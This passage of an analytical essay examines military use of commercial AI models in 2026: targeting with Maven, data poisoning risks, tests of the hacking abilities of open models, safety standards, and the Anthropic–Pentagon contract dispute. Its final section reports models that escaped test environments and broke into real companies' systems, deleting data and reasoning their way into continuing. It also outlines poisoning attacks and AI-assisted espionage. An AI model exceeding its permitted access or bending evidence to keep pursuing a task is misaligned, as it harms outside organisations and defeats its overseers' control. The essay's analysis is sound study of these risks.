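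### What armed forces have used

Some of the US military's use of commercial AI models is public. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that it had completed about 90 per cent of its move from Anthropic's models to other companies' on classified systems, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The move, which followed a dispute over contract limits, was already complete in Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence to help commanders choose targets. Michael said that soldiers using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but the article does not quote him on which model made the fewest mistakes.

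Officials have also confirmed that the Pentagon relied on Maven in the war against Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* *Pentagon officials say Grok was used to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials said in June that Grok had supported the targeting, but Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) attributes the claim to one senior official. "Supported" could mean anything from summarising reports to ranking targets.

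Accounts of Claude's role in particular operations come from press reports. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Claude in the Iran strikes for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* for the claim that Claude ran inside Maven, and Michael's remarks support that claim. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon reportedly also used AI to assess whether strikes were legal. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that the military used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said it could not comment on any operation, according to Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude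 in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026).

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a *New York Times* report that US investigators had found the United States responsible. The strike intensified the debate about AI targeting. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says it exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But even if the United States was responsible, that does not show that AI chose the target, since people working from an old map could make the same mistake.

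### Errors and personal data that come with the model

A military that adapts a commercial model also takes on the model's faults. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the debate about dangerous AI has focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected the use of AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets, which already puts civilians at risk.

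Language models perform worse in some languages than in others, and Khlaaf and Myers West cite evidence of poor accuracy in Arabic. They also cite a 2025 press investigation into the Israeli army's use of American-made models, and say that faulty transcription and translation of intercepted conversations in Gaza influenced the choice of targets. Errors can accumulate across steps. If transcription, translation and name matching are each correct 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, about one result in seven contains a mistake.

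Developers train these models partly on personal information from the web and from data brokers. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that this information could help an army identify and track people. Attackers can recover some training data just by studying a model's answers, and researchers have found that removing a person's data after training can itself expose the data. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want developers to leave personal data out of training altogether.

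A 2026 case supports the worry about targeting but not the proposed remedy. Anthropic disclosed in September that an Iran-linked account had used Claude to compile "targeting handbooks" on US naval forces. According to Prokerala's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026), the material included names from the captions of public military photographs, and it is unclear whether Iran used any of it in an operation. Claude helped gather this information from public sources, so leaving personal data out of its training would probably not have prevented the project. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) covers the same case.

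Defenders of military use can reply that a commercial model brings strengths as well as weaknesses. If it translates Arabic better than the program or overworked linguist it replaces, it reduces mistakes, provided people check its output. But Defense One (2026) warns that the Pentagon's push for faster AI threatens to overwhelm the planners who validate the data. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that figure alone can't show that the checks were careless. A hundred teams working in parallel would have nearly two and a half hours for each target, and planners prepare many targets before a war begins.

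### Flaws that spread from a public model

A commercial model can also contain a deliberately planted flaw. In a poisoning attack, someone puts material where developers will collect it for training, so that the model learns to misbehave when its input contains a certain word or image. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2024), which Khlaaf and colleagues draw on, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how cheap this could be. Large image collections consist of lists of web addresses, some of which have expired. For about $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired addresses to control 0.01 per cent of the images in one such collection.

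The supply chain also includes the many workers developers employ to label data and rate answers, and a hostile or careless one could train unwanted behavior into a model. Military engineers normally rely on traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from and who worked on it. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that nobody can supply such a record for a model trained on much of the web. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

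Dependence on one supplier makes any flaw more dangerous. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", though his worry was that the model might fall behind its competitors. Using several suppliers also means that a fault in one model need not affect every system. It protects less against attacks that work on many models at once, which researchers have repeatedly constructed.

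The main weakness in this argument is that no poisoned public model is known to have caused a defence system to fail. The evidence comes from laboratories, and an attacker would have to get the trigger onto a closed network, which is harder than typing it into a public chatbot. But intelligence systems are built to take in outside material, including enemy messages and web pages, so an enemy could put the trigger there and wait for analysts to collect it.

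### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The abilities that make a model useful to programmers can also make it useful to attackers. Moonshot tried to separate the two uses by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

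Much of the remaining skill probably comes from ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, run tests and repair faults has most of the skills needed to exploit them. The filter looks more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent of the test, but this may not much hinder someone who can retry an attack many times. Because the model's weights are public, Moonshot cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded or stop an attacker by closing an account.

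The British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the predecessor, Kimi K3, by having it attack a simulated company network in a long series of steps. On average, it reached step 17, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. According to TechInformed, the agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if somebody directed it and gave it initial access to the network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping.

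Those results also provide the best argument against alarm about open models. A simulated network of weakly defended machines is much easier to attack than a military one, and the leading American models were well ahead of the open ones. Developers can also release a model in stages. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese company, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. A delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with the strongest models, but they must install the repairs before open models catch up.

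Hostile groups have also used closed models. Fortune (2025) reported that the Chinese state-sponsored attackers of 2025 used Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group with links to Russian espionage that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The group stole a software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how that system was built. Its AI agents also rewrote its malware whenever security products detected it.

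People linked to governments in Mali, China and Iran used Claude for surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Anthropic could detect these operations and cut them off, which nobody can do when a group runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Two meanings of "safety"

Military and civilian engineers borrow each other's standards, so a weak standard in one field can spread to the other. Khlaaf and Myers West think this has begun with AI. They accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", or keeping the trusted terms of safety engineering while changing their meaning.

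Engineers call a system safe if its risk of harming people, the environment or valuable equipment stays within an agreed limit. AI developers often use "safety" to mean alignment, or keeping dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. A targeting model could do well on both and still be unsafe in the engineering sense. For example, it might follow its commander's wishes exactly and refuse every request from an outsider, but mistranslate a sentence used to choose a missile's target.

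The meaning of "safety case" has changed in a similar way. An engineer's safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one purpose in one setting. Society first decides how much risk it will accept, which Chauncey Starr tried to work out for nuclear power. The safety case then has to show that the system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using the safety case to set the target. They also criticise developers for promising that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as one or how likely it may be.

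They give an example of a numerical standard from industry, the safety integrity level, which limits how often a protective system may fail when needed. The last column below adds the number of independent tests a system would have to pass in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it meets the limit.

| Safety integrity level | Highest failure rate | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
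| 1 | 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A model that gave a wrong answer 5 per cent of the time would reach only the lowest level. Running thirty thousand tests is practical for software, but the results prove little unless the tests resemble the situations the system will meet, and nobody can take a representative sample of situations from a future war.

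### What MIL-STD-882 requires

The US military's standard for system safety is MIL-STD-882. Version E, from 2012, requires a programme to identify hazards, rate each by severity and probability, reduce the risk, verify the reduction and record who accepted the remaining risk. Designers should eliminate a hazard if they can. If they can't, they should reduce the risk by changing the design, then by adding safety devices, then by adding warnings, and last by relying on training and procedures.

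In the standard's example figures, a hazard that could kill someone is a high risk if its probability over the life of the item is at least one in 1,000, a serious risk if it is between one in 1,000 and one in a million, and a medium risk below that. Khlaaf and Myers West describe the standard as defining thresholds for acceptable risk. That is slightly too strong, because the military can field a system with a high risk if a senior procurement official formally accepts the risk and a representative of the users agrees. The standard therefore makes it hard to take a large risk unknowingly or without leaving a record.

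By comparison, a developer's report that a model refused 99 per cent of harmful requests is only one piece of evidence. It does not identify the hazards of using that model to rank targets, and nobody has to sign to accept the remaining risk. The standard is a Pentagon rule, not a statute, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive it.

### The reply from AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers answer that the older methods assume engineers can specify what a system should do and trace each failure to a cause. Developers don't write a full specification for a language model. They train it and then test it to find out what it can do, and it may fail because of how a request is worded, even though no part has broken. In *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise, Joshua Clymer and colleagues propose different ways to argue that an advanced AI system is safe.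 A developer might argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted even though it could do harm.

Some specialists in military AI agree that existing certification gives little guidance on AI (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, 2025). AI systems are hard to interpret, may change their behaviour in response to new inputs, and can get worse after deployment. When the specialists wrote, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons required a new review after a "substantial" update but did not define the word. They want AI systems to be tested under unfamiliar conditions and monitored after deployment.

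MIL-STD-882 states that engineers cannot estimate the probability of a software failure from past data, so it grades software by how much control the software has over a hazard. It requires more analysis for software with more control, including analysis of the code where software alone controls a deadly hazard. Analysing the code achieves little for a neural network, because the code is short and the behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training.

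The rest of the standard does not need a full specification. A team can list the ways a wrong target recommendation could kill civilians, remove the model from the most dangerous step, and require a named official to accept the remaining risk. The researchers' reply is therefore a good reason to add new tests to the old procedure, but not to drop it. Khlaaf and Myers West were too quick to dismiss worries about AI acting on its own as speculative. In 2026 AI systems entered outside networks during tests, and a traditional analysis should now include that hazard.

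Khlaaf and Myers West have better evidence that civilian standards spread to the military than the reverse. A Pentagon task force on evaluating foundation models adopted the companies' approach of testing general abilities, and was then replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf and Myers West predict that low military standards will in turn affect policing, energy and border control, but they document no case of this happening with AI. Armies have long accepted risks in war that civil aviation regulators would not, and airliners have not become more dangerous as a result. Military standards can also be stricter than civilian ones, as with American submarines after the loss of the *Thresher*.

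### The military exemption in the EU AI Act

European law separates military from civilian AI by the purpose of the system. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act's preamble explains that national security is the responsibility of the member states, and that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Exempt systems must still comply with international law and national rules.

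The word "exclusively" limits the exemption:

- If a company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies to it.
- If an army lends a military system to the police or a relief agency, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.
- If an army adopts a civilian system, the Act does not apply to the military use.

The exemption also applies only to AI systems, not to the general-purpose models inside them. A company that offers such a model on the European civilian market must meet the Act's requirements for it, regardless of how an army later uses a copy.

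This is the best legal answer to the fear that civilian standards will fall, since a defence ministry's use of a weaker product does not allow a hospital to use it. But although the law separates military from civilian uses, the same fault can cause failures in both. A defence ministry may put a civilian model into a targeting system without any of the checks the Act would require for software that screens job applicants. If its engineers discover a fault in the model, secrecy may keep them from telling civilian users about it.

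### What a rival can see

Other governments have trouble telling civilian models from military ones, so some of the danger comes from what they believe. Hickey thinks the data used in the final stage of training is a better clue to a model's purpose than the algorithms, because the data is specific to the task. He considers weapons and other hardware the clearest clue.

His best example is the Aegis missile defence system, which has narrow abilities. In 2009 Putin supported an American plan to place it in the Black Sea. It could stop short- and medium-range missiles from Iran but would have done little against Russia's long-range ones, so the United States could show that the system was not aimed at Russia. A general model might learn to track both kinds, so Russia would have less reason to believe such a reassurance.

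A chip that trains a medical model can also train a military one, so the United States restricts advanced chips for both civilian and military users in China. Hickey calls this "a coarse tool". The restrictions give Chinese leaders grounds to think that the United States wants to hold back their whole economy, which makes the rivalry worse.

How much this matters depends on how readily civilian progress becomes military strength. Hickey suggests measuring this as the ratio of military improvement to civilian improvement. If civilian models improve by 10 per cent and military ability then rises by 2 per cent, the ratio is 0.2. The closer the ratio gets to 1, the more threatening civilian progress looks. In 2024 he judged the ratio low because armies hardly used foundation models. Maven's role in Iran suggests it has risen since.

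Hickey also offers reasons to be less pessimistic. Small drones need light, fast, specialised models that differ from office assistants, and even a model that could plan a long-range strike would need missiles to carry it out. AI may also help inspectors by comparing satellite images with other sensor data, which could force a cheating state to fake every kind of evidence at once.

He uses the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a template, because inspectors could count the missiles and watch them being destroyed. For AI, he proposes that states test each other's models for dangerous abilities. He admits that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon used, since its owner could change the software after the inspection. Limits on weapons are therefore more practical, as he also concludes.

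Ambiguity about whether AI is civilian or military matters in a crisis, when a government has to decide within days whether a sudden rise in computing activity is a commercial training run or preparation for an attack. It probably hardly matters in long-term rivalry, because a country would fear a much richer and more advanced rival even if all the rival's models were plainly civilian.

### Limits on civilian research

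Once governments see AI as a source of military power, they have reasons to control the people who study it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments to limit publication, travel and foreign collaboration, and university laboratories to start working under military secrecy rules. They argue that officials who don't know which research matters may restrict too much of it. Export controls on AI hardware are already in force. The paper also cites American proposals to place military AI centres in universities, and China's policy of combining civilian and military research.

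This would affect safety directly, because researchers find faults in models partly by publishing them for others to check. A fault that only staff with security clearances may discuss will take longer to repair.

The history of encryption controls gives some reason to doubt that the restrictions would last. Khlaaf and colleagues recall that the United States tightly controlled the export of strong encryption until the 1990s, then relaxed the rules after a long dispute. Companies also keep more AI research secret for commercial reasons than governments do for military ones. An objection to every restriction would also apply to Z.ai's delay, and some secrecy is prudent because the details of a new attack method can do harm if they spread before anyone has a defence.

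Military use can also expose civilian property to attack. Iranian strikes hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates during the war, according to The Soufan Center (2026). Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs an army's targeting model and stores a hospital's records might meet that test, but the attacker would still have to weigh the harm to civilians.

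Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that universities and even individual researchers could become targets. Their fear goes too far for researchers, because civilians lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and publishing a model that an army later adapts is not taking a direct part. The group's proposal for clearer rules makes more sense for buildings and computers, whose owners may not know what military work customers use them for.

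### Separate models, networks and tests

People who want the military to adopt AI quickly can accept much of this and still argue that good organisation would keep military and civilian risks separate. An army could train its own models, run them on classified networks and test them for its own purposes.

Separate military models would solve part of the problem, because engineers could record where the data came from and who worked on it, which would make poisoning harder. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend studying this option, but they warn that such models would make the same kinds of mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe their outputs might still extract data from them. Rivals would also find it easier to recognise separate models as military.

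Training its own general models from scratch would be expensive and slow for a military. In the early years of the chip industry, a company such as Fairchild Semiconductor could get up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the military or NASA, so the government could largely decide what it built. AI companies now get most of their money from civilian customers, and a military would have to match that spending or accept weaker models. It can more easily afford separate models for narrow tasks, such as guiding a drone.

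Classified networks protect the information that soldiers type in and stop outsiders from questioning the model freely, but they can't remove a fault that the model acquired in training. They also make the model less useful. One US official told Vincent that Claude could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems, where staff could not build agents or connect the model to their email. Those limits may prevent some accidents, but the official hoped they would be lifted.

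Military testing is the most promising of the three because it can cover a particular use under realistic conditions, but it has to keep pace with suppliers. If four companies each released a model every three months, the Pentagon would receive sixteen a year, and Hegseth's memorandum allows 30 days to deliver each one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that engineers who keep adjusting a system until it passes tests in Europe may make it worse in the tropics, even if its original training included both.

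None of these measures would stop an attacker from using a civilian model, since the attacker does not need the army's copy. A government could reduce the other risks by paying for separate models and waiting for the results of its own tests. But the Pentagon's current policy is to give soldiers the newest commercial models within weeks, which it can do largely because it does not keep military models separate from civilian ones.

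## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

A military that relies on commercial models also depends on the companies that sell them and the terms those companies set. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on two of those terms. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Claude.

### The contract and the two limits

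American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. These facts are undisputed, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

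Anthropic's policy for defence work was looser than its commercial one, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what soldiers asked Claude to do, and could not change or shut down a model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses", which would let it use Claude for anything the law allows, regardless of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Hegseth's January memorandum extended the demand to all contracts for AI services,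 ordering that they include "any lawful use" wording within 180 days, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

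Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence.

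The formal justification came afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract for the Pentagon, wrote a four-page memo that called Anthropic a hostile party. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." By 6 March the department's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

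### The department's case

The department argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. Congress can restrict a weapon, courts can enforce the restriction, and voters can remove a president who misuses it, but none of them chose Anthropic's management. An "any lawful use" clause keeps every legal limit and removes only those a company has added. If each supplier could add its own limits, commanders would face a different set of rules for each product.

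Private limits can also cause trouble during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander under attack could not wait for an answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

The department's remaining worry was about future models. At the hearing in May, its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A company with moral objections might train its next model to refuse certain tasks or do them badly, and tests might not reveal the change. The worry is reasonable, because researchers cannot yet tell how a model will behave by examining its weights. Hegseth's 30-day target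 for new models makes the problem worse, since the department must trust the supplier again with each update.

The evidence against Anthropic in particular was thin. Lin found that the executive had taken no action, and that Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to the operation. The government also cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency had been using the ordinary commercial version. In court the department dropped its argument that Anthropic could switch off a running model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic stood apart because officials did not trust it, and they cited its statements to the press as one reason.

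### The company's case

Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He defended the two limits with different arguments.

His objection to lethal autonomous warfare was mainly technical. He told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the work, given the harm a mistake could do, and that the company knew this from studying how its models fail. A developer can make that judgment about its model without claiming authority over military operations. Tests could settle the disagreement, and the objection would lapse if models became reliable enough.

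Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was mostly about the law. It argued that AI makes surveillance of Americans possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Few agencies had enough analysts to piece together scattered records on millions of people, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. A model could do that work, and a better model would do more of it, so this objection grows stronger as AI improves. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

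The department has a good argument that Congress should fill any gap in surveillance law, and that a company that fills it by contract is making public policy without a public mandate. Anthropic can reply that any business may decline a sale, and that the government can buy elsewhere or pass a law. That reply is persuasive while competitors exist, but it would be much weaker if one company had the only system capable of an essential task.

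### Authority and reliability

The dispute confused the question of who may decide how the military uses a model with the question of whether the model is safe enough for that use. A government can have full authority to use a system and be wrong about what the system can do, while a supplier with no authority to overrule a general is right about its faults.

An "any lawful use" clause deals only with authority, not reliability. The two issues overlap in the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, so using a very unreliable weapon could itself be illegal. But a lawyer can't determine that until someone has measured the weapon's reliability, and the clause doesn't make anyone responsible for measuring it.

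The department could have refused to be bound by Anthropic's limits and still treated them as a warning. It could have tested Claude for the use in question under its own safety standard, MIL-STD-882, and recorded any remaining risk. The government would still have made the decision, but it would have found it harder to ignore what Anthropic knew. This would have helped less with surveillance, because Anthropic objected mostly to what a system would do when it worked as intended.

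### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in the California case. On 8 April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the other law. It was reluctant to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

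Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, largely for Anthropic. On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the department, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The courts applied different laws, but they also read much the same events differently:

| Issue | Lin, under an older military procurement law | Appeals court majority, under a 2018 supply chain law |
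|---|---|---|
| Whether Anthropic was a risk | No. The law is about covert sabotage, not open disagreement over terms | Yes. The department had "ample support" for its finding |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term the department thought essential |
| Chance to respond | None before the ban | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest it |

Neither court decided whether Claude was fit for autonomous warfare. The majority wrote that the President and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", but it did not judge whether they had done so well. Lin left the department free to choose its suppliers but objected to the wider campaign, including the order that defence contractors stop all business with Anthropic, which no law authorised.

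Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The petition was still pending in mid-November, and the military's exclusion of Claude stands until the court acts. By September, the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude on classified systems.

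### How other companies responded

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

In May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic could not enter new defence contracts at the time. Hegseth's deadline for the "any lawful use" clause was not until July, so the date alone does not prove that all eight had accepted it. But he had already made his expectations clear and shown what could happen to a company that refused.

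Many people in the industry took Anthropic's side in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Technology trade associations told Lin that the measures had left "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen". After the appeals ruling, one of those associations, CCIA, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors faced greater uncertainty. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, an article by lawyers in Law360, advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

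These responses are consistent with self-interest. A company can gain from replacing a competitor and still fear that the government will use the same power against it.

### The June memorandum's terms for suppliers

Trump's June directive, NSPM-11, turned the department's worry about interruption into a general rule. Contracts must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations that links this clause directly to the dispute. Agencies must also buy from several suppliers and end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though agencies can grant limited waivers.

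The clause about interruption would not have resolved the original disagreement, because Anthropic already could not disable a model it had delivered, and a limit on use is not an interruption. Using several suppliers protects against interruption better than the clause does, since a company can always decline to sell its next model.

The clause protects soldiers from losing a system during a battle, but it also makes safety problems harder to fix. A supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would need approval before it could withdraw or repair the model. If officials took weeks to approve a repair, the faulty model would stay in use during that time.

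### What strategic value did to Anthropic's bargaining position

Claude's value to the Pentagon gave Anthropic some leverage. Hegseth wanted the model enough that he threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it, Michael kept negotiating after the ban, and the department needed months to replace Claude. But Claude's value also made officials less willing to let a company restrict its use. Anthropic lost the contract mainly because other companies would supply a similar model without the limits.

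Anthropic did better with Mythos, its model known for finding software flaws. In April, while the government was defending the ban in court, senior White House officials talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos. Fudan University reports that the National Security Agency was still using an early version in June. Officials who wanted that ability had no equal substitute, so scarcity seems to have helped Anthropic more than strategic importance did. Scarcity also led to new controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company temporarily shut off access to them worldwide.

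The ban fits awkwardly with the strategic priority argument. If having the best AI as soon as possible mattered above all, the department should have kept Claude on the terms it had accepted for two years, at least until it had an equal replacement. Instead, at the start of a war, it chose to replace a model it admired. The department's defenders can answer that, over a long rivalry, a slightly weaker model without conditions is worth more than a better one with them. That is a reasonable judgement, but it puts control over how the model is used ahead of having the best model as soon as possible.

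The outcome also resembles a race between companies. Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of two uses but could not prevent the military from pursuing them, because a competitor could supply a model instead. A law or common standard would bind every supplier and address the department's complaint that a private company was making the rules.

We cannot tell from one case how such disputes usually end. Personal hostility and party politics affected this one, and a different administration might have let the contract lapse. We also cannot tell from the outcome how much safety the two limits provided. Losing the limits changed little unless the military planned at least one of the uses, in which case the danger now depends on how reliable the replacement models are and how carefully the department tests them.

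## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about strategic cost

The courts in the Anthropic case did not have to decide how reliable a leading AI model is. During the case, between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute all disclosed that models had acted against real outside targets during tests. The strategic priority argument treats safety as a disadvantage in competition. These incidents suggest that unsafe models have disadvantages too, and a country has to weigh both when deciding how fast to proceed.

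### Models that entered real systems

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

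Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In August, while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, the company found a fourth incident, from January, among test records that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious. In all four cases the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but an error in the setup had left it connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes all four:

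| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong signs that it was not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional one |
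| An internal research model | Entered accounts belonging to unrelated organisations | Stopped when it realised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Went on after it had tried to abandon the task and could not |

In July Anthropic said the first three incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to think its targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now blames recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

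Anthropic tested the models by rerunning them from points partway through the incidents. When Anthropic added signs that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no aim beyond the assigned task, so these incidents fall short of a full loss of control. But operators can stop a model only if they notice that something is wrong. The runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic found the January incident seven months later. Its testing before release had not shown that the models might behave this way. Much of the account is Anthropic's judgement of its own models, so the company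 has given METR wide access to investigate.

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and *The Indian Express* reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). With so many developers affected, one company's carelessness is a poor explanation.

### The British test

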